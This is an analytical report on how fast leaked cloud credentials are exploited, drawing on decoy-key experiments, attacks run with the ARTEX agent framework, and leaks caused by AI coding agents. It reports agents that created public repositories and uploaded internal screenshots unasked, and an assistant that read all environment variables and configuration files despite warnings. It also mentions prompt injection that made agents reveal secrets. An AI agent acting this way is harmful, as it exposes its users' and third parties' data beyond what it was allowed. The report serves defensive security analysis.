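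The security consultancy Cybenari compared more places than anyone before it, leaving one decoy key in each. ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* lists the study's fastest times, from under a minute on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, to almost a week on Docker Hub, where developers share packaged software. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translation of the study, adds the places where nobody tried the key, including the code hosts GitLab and Bitbucket and a Pastebin text protected by the password 123456.

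Clutch Security ran a similar comparison in 2024. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that outsiders used keys posted on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, those on PyPI (the main registry of Python packages) within hours, and those on GitLab and several forums within one to five days. They explored Clutch's test accounts and tried to gain more permissions and run costly jobs.

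| Experiment | Where | Decoys | What counted as use | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourke and Grzelak, 2018 | Git hosting service | New keys every half hour for about a week | Any logged call | 30 minutes (82% of keys used) |
| | Text-sharing site | Same | Same | 12 to 48 hours (9% used) |
| Comparitech | GitHub | Not given | Any logged call | 1 minute |
| Orca Security, 2023 | GitHub | One repository, two files | Any logged call | 2 minutes |
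| | Public AWS storage folders | 13 | Same | 8 hours |
| | AWS's registry of packaged software | Not given | Same | 4 months |
| | Docker Hub | Not given | Same | Never; nobody opened the package |
| Unit 42, 2023 | GitHub | Not given | Calls by one attacker | Within 5 minutes |
| Pack, 2024 | GitHub | 1 | Any alert | Minutes |
| | Online shop | 1 | Same | 3 days |
| McCarthy, 2024 | GitLab | 1 | Any sign of attackers | None in a week |
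| Cybenari, from ThreatDown and prog.world | npm | 1 | Any alert | Under 60 seconds |
| | PyPI | 1 | Same | 119 seconds |
| | GitHub | 1 | Same | 127 seconds |
| | Pastebin, no password | 1 | Same | 50 minutes |
| | Own web server | 1 | Same | 47 hours |
| | Docker Hub | 1 | Same | 6.9 days |
| | GitLab, Bitbucket, JSFiddle | 1 each | Same | Never |
| Clutch, from Help Net Security, 2024 | GitHub, Docker Hub | Not given | Use by attackers | Minutes |
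| | PyPI, Pastebin, Postman's forum | Not given | Same | Hours |
| | GitLab, JSFiddle, Reddit and others | Not given | Same | 1 to 5 days |
| | npm, private GitHub snippets | Not given | Same | Never |
| Entro, from Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | Not given | Any access attempt | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Codatus, 2026 | GitHub, private repositories made public | 75 | Calls by outsiders, excluding AWS | 6 minutes at the fastest, mostly about 8 |

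### How far to trust the times

Headlines usually quote the fastest time, which depends on how many decoys the researchers planted. Suppose the time to first use follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 minutes, so that a key nobody has tried yet is equally likely to be tried in any given minute. The fastest time among n decoys would then average 60/n minutes, which is an hour for one decoy and one minute for 60. In both cases, half of all leaked keys would go unused for at least about 42 minutes. The averages and typical times from Entro and Codatus are therefore better guides for a key's owner than the fastest times, though a cautious owner still has to plan for an unlucky case.

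Many of the samples, some of them a single decoy, are too small to rank the places by how soon outsiders try a leaked key. Outsiders took minutes to try a key on Docker Hub in Clutch's experiment and 6.9 days in Cybenari's, and nobody even opened Orca's package there. The studies also disagree about npm, where Cybenari's key was the fastest to be tried and Clutch's was never tried. If outsiders tried half of the keys leaked on GitLab, Cybenari's key and McCarthy's would both have gone untried a quarter of the time by chance.

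The package may also affect how soon someone tries a key. Scanners have to download and unpack a Docker image before searching it, so they might select images by name or popularity. Cybenari gave its image a tempting name, but nobody tried the key for a week. Nobody has published a comparison that varies these details one at a time.

The first attempt to use a leaked key may also not come from a thief. Pack found that almost all the attempts on the GitHub decoy came from one company, identified as GitGuardian in CyberWire's podcast *Leaking your AWS API keys, on purpose?* (2024). Pack added there that the first attempt came from AWS itself, which tests keys that GitHub reports to it. Only a couple of addresses had a record of suspicious scanning. An experiment that counts every alert can therefore record the issuer's own safety check as the fastest attack. Codatus avoided this by listing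 AWS separately.

Another problem with Cybenari's npm result is that the package was a small program with the key written into it, so anyone who ran it used the key. Cybenari's researcher believes that some legitimate services automatically download and run every new package, and admits that they may have set off some of the alarms. One address repeatedly called AWS with keys from both package registries, which looks more like an attacker, but the use in under 60 seconds could still have come from a harmless machine.

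Lists of known malicious addresses don't help much in telling callers apart. Cybenari checked its 45 callers against 92 services that rate IP addresses, and only nine of the 4,140 ratings were malicious or suspicious. A caller's next actions are better evidence. In Comparitech's experiment, for example, somebody tried to start 1,000 large servers, which has no innocent explanation.

Some attackers avoid decoys, which makes leaks look safer than they are. The best evidence of this is EleKtra-Leak's list of suspect accounts. Ayrey (2024) showed in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* that AWS keys from the free decoy service can be recognised by their identifiers, without testing the keys. Thinkst's paid decoys were not affected. Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that decoys made from templates are also easy to spot because they don't fit the organisation they supposedly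 come from. But Weinberg tested only 64 decoys on simulated scanners, and used a formula in place of human judges.

Many callers take no care to avoid decoys. Pack's GitHub repository was called Canaries and contained a note explaining that the keys were there for research, but many calls using those keys still came in.

Nearly all the results in the table are for AWS keys, because they are valuable to thieves and easy for a researcher to make safe. The times may not apply to a database password, which a scanner often can't test without knowing the server's address, or to a key for a service that few criminals know how to profit from. Even for AWS keys, it matters where the key is left. Orca left one on a server that anybody could log in to, and recorded hundreds of attempts to install malware there but none to use the key.

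Time to first use also combines two steps, collecting the key and testing it. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) separated them by putting decoy keys on a web server that logged each time a visitor read one. In six cases the first AWS call came between about 30 and 105 seconds after a visitor read the key, and in a seventh it took 37 minutes. The calls often came from a different machine from the one that collected the key, and some came at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts shut the server down. A long period without any use of a leaked key is therefore poor evidence that nobody has a copy.

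Clutch concludes from its experiment that rotating keys fails, which is a stronger claim than the results support. *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that Clutch replaced its keys every hour, leaked the replacements too, and found that outsiders compromised them at the same rate. This shows that replacing keys on a schedule won't prevent the next leak from being found, but it doesn't show that rotation fails after a leak, because an owner who rotates a key normally keeps the new one private.

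### Why keys that outsiders try within minutes still work years later

Outsiders try decoys within minutes on the same site where Truffle Security counted more than half a million live credentials, with a median age of 784 days. These findings seem to conflict, even for AWS keys alone. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had all worked when its scanners first found them during the previous four years. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% still worked. AWS gave a creation date for 2,903 of the live keys, and half of those were more than five years old.

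Both findings can be true because trying a key usually doesn't lead to its revocation. In Codatus's experiment, 134 of the 139 outside uses only checked that the key worked. Such a check adds nothing to the bill and breaks nothing. Codatus noticed because it was reading the logs, which the owner of a forgotten project has no particular reason to do. Some owners don't respond even when AWS warns them directly. Of the still-active user accounts behind Truffle Security's keys, 12% carried the restriction that AWS applies when it finds a key exposed.

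Nobody goes on from testing a key unnoticed to doing damage that the owner would notice, perhaps partly because there is little to take. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents, and the company concludes that the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment. An intruder looking for customer data would find none in such an account and leave.

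That is less convincing for cryptocurrency miners, who need only permission to start servers and don't care what else the account contains. Many of the leaked keys seem to give that permission. Of the 1,157 users whose permissions Truffle Security could read, 976 were administrators, though administrators are overrepresented because they are more likely to be allowed to look up their own permissions. The typical account's bill was three cents that July, so nobody can have been mining on it that month. AWS's restrictions and account suspensions may have kept some miners out.

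Survivorship bias must account for part of the difference, because owners and AWS shut off keys that miners have used to run up large bills, and those keys then drop out of the counts. The early revocations that Leon recorded are consistent with this, but they don't show whether the owners had seen an attack or had only noticed their own mistake.

The type of credential probably explains much of the half-million total, since many of those keys would be hard for a thief to profit from, but it can't explain why AWS keys survive. Where a key leaked seems to matter less than the table might suggest. Truffle Security found more of its AWS keys on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, than anywhere else, and none of these experiments planted a decoy there. But most of the datasets with keys in them were copies of public code, so those keys had usually been exposed on a code-sharing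 site already. Location may matter more for keys that leaked only in a Docker image or on GitLab, where some decoys went untried for days and others were never tried.

For AWS keys, the best-supported explanation is that outsiders test most leaked keys, find little they want and leave without the owner noticing. A key that has survived may still be valuable. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the CISA contractor's public repository had exposed keys to AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, for almost six months before anybody told the agency. In Truffle Security's sample, nine accounts had each spent more than $10,000 in one month.

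AWS could test these explanations with records it already holds. For a random sample of leaked keys, it would need to match the date of the leak with the date a stranger first used the key, what the stranger did after testing it, and when and why the key stopped working. If strangers had never tried most of the surviving keys, the better explanation would be where the keys were leaked or that strangers failed to find them. If strangers had tested the keys and left, low value would be the better explanation. A burst of server rentals shortly before many revocations would show how much survivorship distorts the scans.

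Outside researchers could answer part of this question by planting decoy keys for several services, in several places and with different apparent value. They would assign each combination at random and leave the keys live for years. They could not measure how long leaked keys usually stay valid, because they would decide when to revoke the decoys.

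## Reported attacks: what AI agents change for the attacker

Most of the outsiders who tried Codatus's decoys only checked that a key worked. Going further takes work, because an attacker has to find out what the key gives access to, decide what is worth taking and fix whatever fails along the way. In autumn 2026, Microsoft and the FBI described attackers who had handed much of that work to AI agents.

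### The ARTEX case

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user states a goal in plain language. Agents running on a language model from an outside provider then plan the steps, run the tools and react to the results. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and malicious users had adopted it by August.

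The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Copies and modified versions still circulate. Attackers also adopted older testing tools, such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, but much more slowly (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*).

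Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets. An application secret is a password that a program uses to sign in to an organisation's Microsoft systems. Anyone who has it can do whatever the organisation allows that program to do.

McDaniel's sponsored article on Help Net Security describes an intrusion in which an agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked application secret and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store credentials. An owner who revoked the leaked secret at that point would still have had to replace everything the intruder could have read in the vault.

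The intrusion was part of a wider campaign. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October attackers used still-valid application credentials to sign in to several organisations' systems from a single IP address. In one case they also took stored files and used the victim's AI services, much as callers had tried to do with Entro's decoy keys. The security company Todyl published its own findings about the same address a day before Microsoft did, so Microsoft is not the only source for the sign-ins.

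### When the five minutes began

The five minutes began when the agent started its search. The secret had leaked earlier, perhaps that morning or perhaps years before. The live credentials that Truffle Security found in public code had a median exposure of 784 days. If this secret was typical of them, its owner had already had more than two years to revoke it.

McDaniel nevertheless writes that what has changed is the time between a leak and its first abuse. The Microsoft case can't support that claim. Suppose a developer leaks a secret on 1 March, an agent starts searching at 10:00 on 28 October, and data starts leaving the vault at 10:05. If nobody else tried the secret in between, the time to first use was almost eight months. It would be practically the same if the agent had needed one minute instead of five.

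Ordinary scanners already find and try AWS keys on GitHub within minutes, sometimes in under a minute, so AI agents have little room to be faster. Agents could shorten the time before attackers use credentials that ordinary scanners overlook, but the Microsoft case doesn't show whether the credential involved was one of those.

To settle this with decoys, researchers would need to leak application secrets now and compare the results with a figure from before ARTEX. The published experiments don't include such a figure.

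The FBI's most quoted figure is also measured from when attackers first target a victim, not from a leak. In its November alert, the FBI reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. Many of the entry methods listed in the alert exploit a flaw in the victim's software and involve no leaked credential. The figure also describes only the faster intrusions. To judge how much time ARTEX saved, a reader would need a figure for similar attacks without it.

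The FBI took the three-hour figure from another publication, which it also cites for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT companies. The figure may therefore describe a single campaign. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft attributes the attack on ConnectWise customers to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used ARTEX to speed up the break-in and then abused application credentials across customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

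### After the first sign-in

Attackers already had fast programs before they had AI agents. A program that Unit 42 observed in 2023 exploited leaked credentials within minutes, but it only mined cryptocurrency, even if the account held a customer database.

An agent can change its plan when it meets something unexpected. In the Microsoft case, a batch of requests to the key vault failed because they were written for the wrong version of its interface. About 28 seconds later, corrected requests succeeded, and no person had stepped in. With an ordinary script, the attacker would have had to notice the error and rewrite the code. (A well-written script would have used the right version in the first place, so the 28 seconds say more about coping with an unfamiliar system than about speed.)

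The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, lists such quick corrections among the signs of an attack by agents. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI in general. The notice also lists the use of newly discovered credentials, which probably matters more to the owner of a leaked key. If that key gives access to other stored keys, the owner has more to revoke with each step the agent takes.

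The November alert describes agents working out what stolen Azure credentials permitted, with individual checks taking less than a second, and testing the permissions of compromised AWS users. In some intrusions, the agents added their own credentials to existing applications. These added credentials can keep working after the owner revokes the leaked one. But security software blocked the agents when they tried to move on to the servers that control a victim's whole network.

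Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* that the security company Arctic Wolf recorded attacks on AWS that used AntiFox, a tool McDaniel describes as derived from ARTEX. Amazon's specialists found campaigns to steal access keys for AI models. They could not independently confirm everything the agents had recorded in their logs, so an investigator can't take such a log as proof that the thefts it lists succeeded.

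ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the work. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) likewise describes established hacking groups using the tool to speed up what they already did, including attacks on credentials.

Cheaper labour could still change which leaked keys get abused. Suppose one live key in 200 opens something worth $5,000 to a thief, so that the average key is worth $25. Exploring every account would lose money if each one took a person an hour that they valued at $50, but it would be profitable if an agent could do it for $2 per account. Attackers would then have a reason to return to keys they had tested and ignored.

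Most of those second looks would find nothing valuable, since the typical live AWS key seems to belong to an abandoned experiment. The danger is greatest for the minority of keys that give access to something valuable and have gone unexploited because nobody checked what they opened. This is an inference from the effort of checking keys, and the reported cases don't test it.

The agents' speed also makes them easier to notice. The FBI describes ARTEX traffic as noisy enough to set off alarms, but warns that the attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response. Tracebit, which sells decoys, describes 59 test runs in AWS in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. The agent touched a decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. The tests began inside the cloud rather than in public code, so they don't show how soon an agent would find a leaked key. An alarm within five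 minutes is also of limited use if a person has to read it before the response starts. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI now asks organisations to contain such attacks automatically.

### What an agent finds without a scanner

An agent can look for credentials without a purpose-built scanner. GitGuardian catalogued roughly 45 attack frameworks similar to ARTEX, counting variants, and McDaniel reports that only four came with a scanner the agent could use. The others relied on general abilities, such as running commands and reading web pages.

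GitGuardian tested whether those abilities were enough by running a version of ARTEX without a scanner on a simulated GitHub repository. The repository contained nine fake credentials, in configuration files, in the commit history and on side branches (parallel versions of the project). The agent ran on Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, in an isolated environment with no real systems to attack. GitGuardian used five prompts, some of which told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

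Antipov reports that the agent searched for credentials in nine of the 15 runs, starting after 6 to 13 seconds, and found eight of the nine credentials in each of those runs. It did not start a search in the other six. Even a general request for a security assessment could lead it to read configuration files and old commits. Models have also looked for credentials outside ARTEX. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that models in training had looked for leaked keys.

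The eight included AWS and Azure credentials, a database password, a GitHub token and a key for a language model. The simulated developer had deleted the AWS key right after publishing it, but the agent recovered it from the commit history. The agent missed a credential in a commit that no longer belonged to any branch. Brizinov built a program to look for such commits, so a specialised program did better than the agent on this kind of leak.

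The model's restrictions kept the agent from using what it had found, but such restrictions protect owners only when the attacker chooses a model that has them. The FBI reports that attackers mostly run ARTEX on Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. These are fairly cheap and showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the task as a penetration test.

The EleKtra-Leak attacker's programs were already recovering deleted keys from the history in 2023, so the database password is more interesting. Scanners that rely on fixed patterns struggle with passwords, but a language model can read the surrounding code to see what a string is for. It might also find the database's address in a neighbouring file, which would let an attacker try a password that ordinary scanners cannot test.

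The same ability would help attackers use credentials that are useless on their own, such as the GitHub App key that a CISA contractor leaked. Owners of such credentials have had some protection because scanners couldn't interpret them. Agents weaken that protection for old leaks as well as new ones, so several years without signs of misuse are no longer much reassurance about a password in an old repository.

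GitGuardian's test supports this only in part. It used one small repository that the company had filled with secrets, and Antipov doesn't mention any comparison with an ordinary scanner on the same files. Scanners easily recognise the formats of several of the eight credentials, so the agent's advantage may have been limited to one or two of them.

Searching all of GitHub this way would also be expensive. Developers made 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, and having a model read them would cost about $194,000 even at a hundredth of a cent each. It would make more sense for an attacker to find promising repositories with an ordinary scanner or search engine, or to choose a company first and have an agent search everything it has published. A large organisation with many old repositories is therefore at greater risk from agents than the owner of a hobby project.

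### What the case reports can establish

The Microsoft case shows that an agent can get from a search to a real organisation's stored data in minutes, which no laboratory test could have shown. One well-documented intrusion is enough to establish that this is possible. Microsoft is also well placed to time the steps, because it owns both GitHub and the cloud service that the attackers entered.

One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Companies write up the intrusions that stand out, and would not have reported an agent that searched for an hour and found only keys that no longer worked. Nobody has published the number of such failures, so we can't calculate what share of searches succeed or tell whether five minutes is typical.

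Counts of ARTEX installations don't show how many attacks took place, because installing the program isn't itself an attack and some installations belong to researchers and authorised testers. The FBI's November alert mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. ThreatRoundup gives a later count of 8,427, covering June to late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program. The FBI gave no number of incidents in its December notice.

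The reported cases may also not be representative of all attacks. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex" in the text a program sends to identify itself, which makes those attacks easy to attribute. An attacker who changes that text and signs in with a valid credential can look like an ordinary user.

Most of the companies supplying this evidence sell protection against the threats they describe. Microsoft sells security software, and GitGuardian promotes automated credential rotation. Their commercial interest is a reason to check what each timing measures before accepting a vendor's conclusion from it, but not a reason to reject the timings.

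Even the basic facts of a case can differ between versions of the same alert. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" the systems of more than 2,250 customers. In the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) republished six days later, the attack led to "attempted sign-ins" at the same number of customers, which would be true even if every sign-in had failed.

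## Leaks caused by AI coding agents: rates, routes and one case in full

Some AI coding agents publish their owners' credentials. In the most quoted measurement, GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

### What the 3.2% measures

GitGuardian identified Claude Code's commits by a line that the tool normally adds to each commit message, naming Claude as a co-author. This method misses an agent's work if the developer turns the line off or copies the code into their own commit, so the comparison group includes some AI-written code. GitGuardian describes that group in one place as all public commits and in another as human-only commits. Leaving out the marked Claude Code commits would hardly change the average, since they made up 0.4% of the total.

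Both percentages probably measure the number of secrets per hundred commits, not the share of commits that contain a secret. The 1.5% matches the year's average of 14.8 secrets per thousand public commits. Claude Code accounted for 0.9% of the secrets and 0.4% of the commits, which works out to about 33 secrets per thousand commits. If GitGuardian calculated the rates this way, a commit containing ten secrets counts ten times, and a fairly small number of commits with many secrets each could produce much of the gap.

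The gap also closed during the year. In GitGuardian's monthly figures, Claude Code's leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per thousand commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that the rates began to converge around September, when Anthropic released its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

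These monthly figures don't fit the annual rate of 3.2 per hundred, or 32 per thousand. December alone supplied 2.16 million of the roughly 7.8 million marked commits, so even if every earlier month had been as bad as August, the worst month, the average for the year would have been only 26 per thousand. GitGuardian must have counted the monthly and annual figures differently, and "twice the rate" may therefore overstate the gap. Both sets of figures show that Claude Code commits leaked more than others for part of 2025, but neither covers the models that developers have used since.

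### Why the gap doesn't show that agents cause more leaks

The simplest alternative explanation is that the commits were bigger. From April 2025, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones on average, so twice as many secrets would be the same rate per line. GitGuardian also reports that the difference in size had evened out by the end of the year, as had the difference in leaks, although elsewhere in the same report it describes Claude Code commits as consistently larger. GitGuardian suggests that leaks fell because the model, or the way people worked with it, had improved, but smaller commits could also explain some of the fall.

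The projects probably differed as well. A new application that connects to five outside services has more keys to leak than a bug fix in an old program. GitGuardian observes that people who start programming with AI help favour ready-made services such as Supabase, an online database service. Leaks of Supabase credentials rose by 992% in 2025, and leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. If developers used Claude Code mostly for new projects of this kind, its commits would have leaked more even if the agent had handled every key as carefully as a person would.

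Inexperience is a less convincing explanation than it seems, because the developers whose leaks Meli and colleagues studied were about as experienced as others. But their data came from 2017 and 2018, when somebody who couldn't program had little chance of publishing an application. The number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and many of the newcomers started with an AI assistant.

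GitGuardian argues that developers remain in control of the commit, and that some ignore warnings or tell the agent to put a key in the code. That argument is fair when a developer reads each change before it goes out, but less so when the agent commits and pushes unattended. The commit's co-author line doesn't show which of these happened.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same developers similar tasks, randomly choose which ones they do with an agent, supply harmless test credentials and count how many end up in public commits. GitGuardian's comparison can't separate them because the developers chose when to use the tool.

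### Credentials in the agents' own files

Agents also have their own files for settings, instructions, lists of connected tools and records of past conversations. Many of these files are in the project folder with the code, so a developer or agent that pushes the whole folder publishes them too.

Claude Code, for example, asks the developer for permission before it runs many commands, and offers an option not to ask again. If the developer chooses that option, the tool saves the command in a settings file, including any password in it, such as one for a database. The developer has only clicked a button and may not know that the file exists.

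The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for credentials leaked in this way and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords, API keys and server login credentials (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*).

*Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings file meant for the developer's own machine. It reports another 1,160 in the commit history, in a settings file that teams share on purpose, and in saved conversations with the agent. These add up to 2,282, which is 257 short of Apiiro's total. The two smaller figures may count repositories rather than secrets, in which case their sum exceeds the 1,994 affected repositories because 288 had leaks in both groups of places. On either reading, about half of the leaks were in the local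 settings file, and a developer who cleaned up only that file would have missed the rest.

Instruction files differ in that people usually write them. An agent reads them at the start of each session to learn how the project works. The security company Radware searched about 100,000 of these files in about 45,000 public repositories. It collected every string that might be a credential, had a language model (Claude Haiku) judge each one in context, and checked by hand those the model accepted. Radware's *The New .env* reports about 100 credentials for outside services that appeared to work, and about 300 less valuable ones, such as passwords for test systems. Of the keys that Radware could safely test, 60% still worked.

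Few of the files contained credentials. Radware's headline rate of 0.7% is for the file type with the highest rate, and it includes the test passwords. About one in 500 GEMINI.md files, which Google's coding agent reads, contained valuable credentials. The search left out CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, the instruction files for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so its results can't be compared with the figures for Claude Code's commits.

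One leak Radware saw repeatedly was a troubleshooting note in which the developer had marked a placeholder as the problem and a real key below it as the solution. In two thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared nowhere else in the documentation. The developers seem to have treated the instruction file as a private note to an assistant.

Radware concludes that humans, not agents, put the keys there. It traced each leaked line to the commit that introduced it and found signs of AI authorship in only 10 to 16% of those commits. Human error is therefore the likely cause of most of these leaks, but the share involving AI could be higher because a person may commit an agent-written file without marking it as such, and because some agents save facts from a conversation, including keys, into these files as "memories".

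The largest of these counts concerns files that connect agents to other tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for a language model to use outside services such as a design program or a database. The agent needs a configuration file listing those services, and often a credential for each. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which it confirmed that 2,117 worked. (That is 8.8%, but the other 91.2% includes secrets that GitGuardian couldn't test, so the share isn't comparable with Radware's 60%.)

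Many developers who leaked these credentials were probably following setup guides. GitGuardian points out that guides for popular MCP services put the user's key directly in the configuration file, and that examples for the Postgres database include the full address with user name and password. The count covers files that agents use, whoever wrote them, so it shows how the spread of agents creates leaks, but not that any agent made a mistake.

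Personal AI assistants have caused the same kind of leak. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in January 2026, keeps its working files in a folder that some users published. Within days GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in these folders. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology company's servers.

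### Agents that publish to solve a problem

In all of these cases, someone published a folder without noticing what was in it. Glow Labs, by contrast, found agents that had created a new public location and put company material there.

The cause was that GitHub accepts image attachments only through the browser, while coding agents work from the command line. Developers often ask an agent to prove that a change to the user interface works, and the natural proof is a screenshot attached to the proposed change. Because they couldn't attach the screenshots, some agents uploaded them to a public repository and linked to them.

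Glow found that AI coding agents had leaked more than 13,000 internal company screenshots to over 900 public GitHub repositories (Markovic, 2026). The screenshots came from developers at 343 tech firms (Corvin, 2026). In 93% of cases the images were in repositories under an employee's own user name, so a company that monitors only its official GitHub account would not have seen them.

A developer at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees asked an agent to check a correction to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The agent ran on the developer's laptop, so nothing appeared in the manufacturer's own GitHub organisation, and the images were still online when Glow got in touch.

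The method also spread. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the approach as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Within a week they had uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

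Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a test version of Minesweeper. Nobody had told the agent to publish anything. It could not attach images from the private repository, reasoned that they had to be hosted elsewhere, and created a new public repository for them. One reproduction doesn't show how often agents would do this, but it makes it unlikely that the employees had all asked for public repositories.

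Markovic describes leaks of billing records, a treasury console and unreleased features, but not of credentials. The same route could expose credentials too, because settings pages and terminal windows often display keys. Text scanners won't find a key in an image, whether defenders or attackers run them, so attackers might take longer to exploit such a key than one in a source file. Nobody has tested this with decoy keys.

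### Credentials that leak through a prompt

A credential can leave the owner's control without appearing on GitHub. Most coding agents send what they read to a language model on another company's servers. If an agent opens a file containing passwords, the passwords become part of the prompt (the text sent to the model) and may then end up in logs and saved conversations.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes such a case from the network security company NordLayer. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so it read out all the computer's environment variables. These are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and they often include credentials. Over ten sessions, the assistant kept reading entire configuration files despite earlier warnings, exposing passwords for live systems and tokens for a human resources system.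 Checking whether one setting exists doesn't require reading all the others. The account relies at least partly on what the assistant wrote about its own actions, which is weaker evidence than a log.

Attackers can also make agents reveal credentials by placing hostile instructions in text that the agents read. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that this happened with tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

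Whether a password in a prompt counts as leaked depends on who can read the prompt. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tried to measure this with decoys. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The decoys were AWS keys for empty accounts, server passwords, web addresses and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The team put each decoy in only one prompt and sent that prompt to only one provider, so they could trace any use of a decoy to a specific model, company and privacy setting.

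*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore takes this to mean that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. For some of the prompts stolen in the other two break-ins, the sender had used a setting to ask the provider not to store them, but this can't protect a prompt from someone who copies it as it arrives.

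KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that the thieves tested some of the keys within hours, listed storage folders, searched AWS's credential stores and tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense. They also tried to add users to keep their access. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers at once, because someone on a single rented server used keys sent to both. That attacker started using ARTEX on 1 November, but only to confirm that keys they already had still worked.

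KBY Technologies' figure of "within hours" is slower than the minutes outsiders need to test keys leaked on public GitHub. The comparison is loose because KBY Technologies gives neither an average nor the share of keys tested that fast. A slower pace is plausible, though, because anybody can read a public repository, while only the intruder can read a provider's traffic. But the owner is less likely to be warned, because nobody outside the provider could have seen these keys being stolen, whereas a scanner can find a key in public code and alert its owner.

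Some resellers of AI services recorded the prompts that passed through them, so not every reader was an intruder. One person in France typed passwords from two prompts by hand to try to log in to a server. The experiment doesn't show how likely a real credential in a prompt is to be stolen, because Dragos chose which services to test and put a decoy in every prompt, and nobody has published how many ordinary prompts contain a live key.

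### The Together AI case

Two days after Moore's report, Together AI disclosed an incident that combined a leak on GitHub with a theft of prompts. The company runs openly available language models on its own servers for paying customers. In *Security event* (2026), published on 21 November, it notified customers that the incident affected prompts they had sent in June and July. Faisal (2026) describes the sequence of events in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

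Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, which it says it was authorised to do. The samples came from requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly sent on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July. Together AI kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face.

An AI coding agent working on xorl, a public GitHub repository belonging to Together AI, committed a credential that gave access to the private store of prompts. The company's automated scanning detected the credential, and the company reverted the commit. By then an outsider had copied the credential and used it to download the samples.

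The outsider then searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found, five of which were Dragos's decoys. Together AI is still reviewing whether the samples also contained real credentials. It has hired outside investigators and is working with the police, and it says it has no reason to think the outsider passed the prompts on. It understands that the samples have since been deleted, though no third party can verify that every copy is gone. The company has also changed how it issues credentials and uses coding agents.

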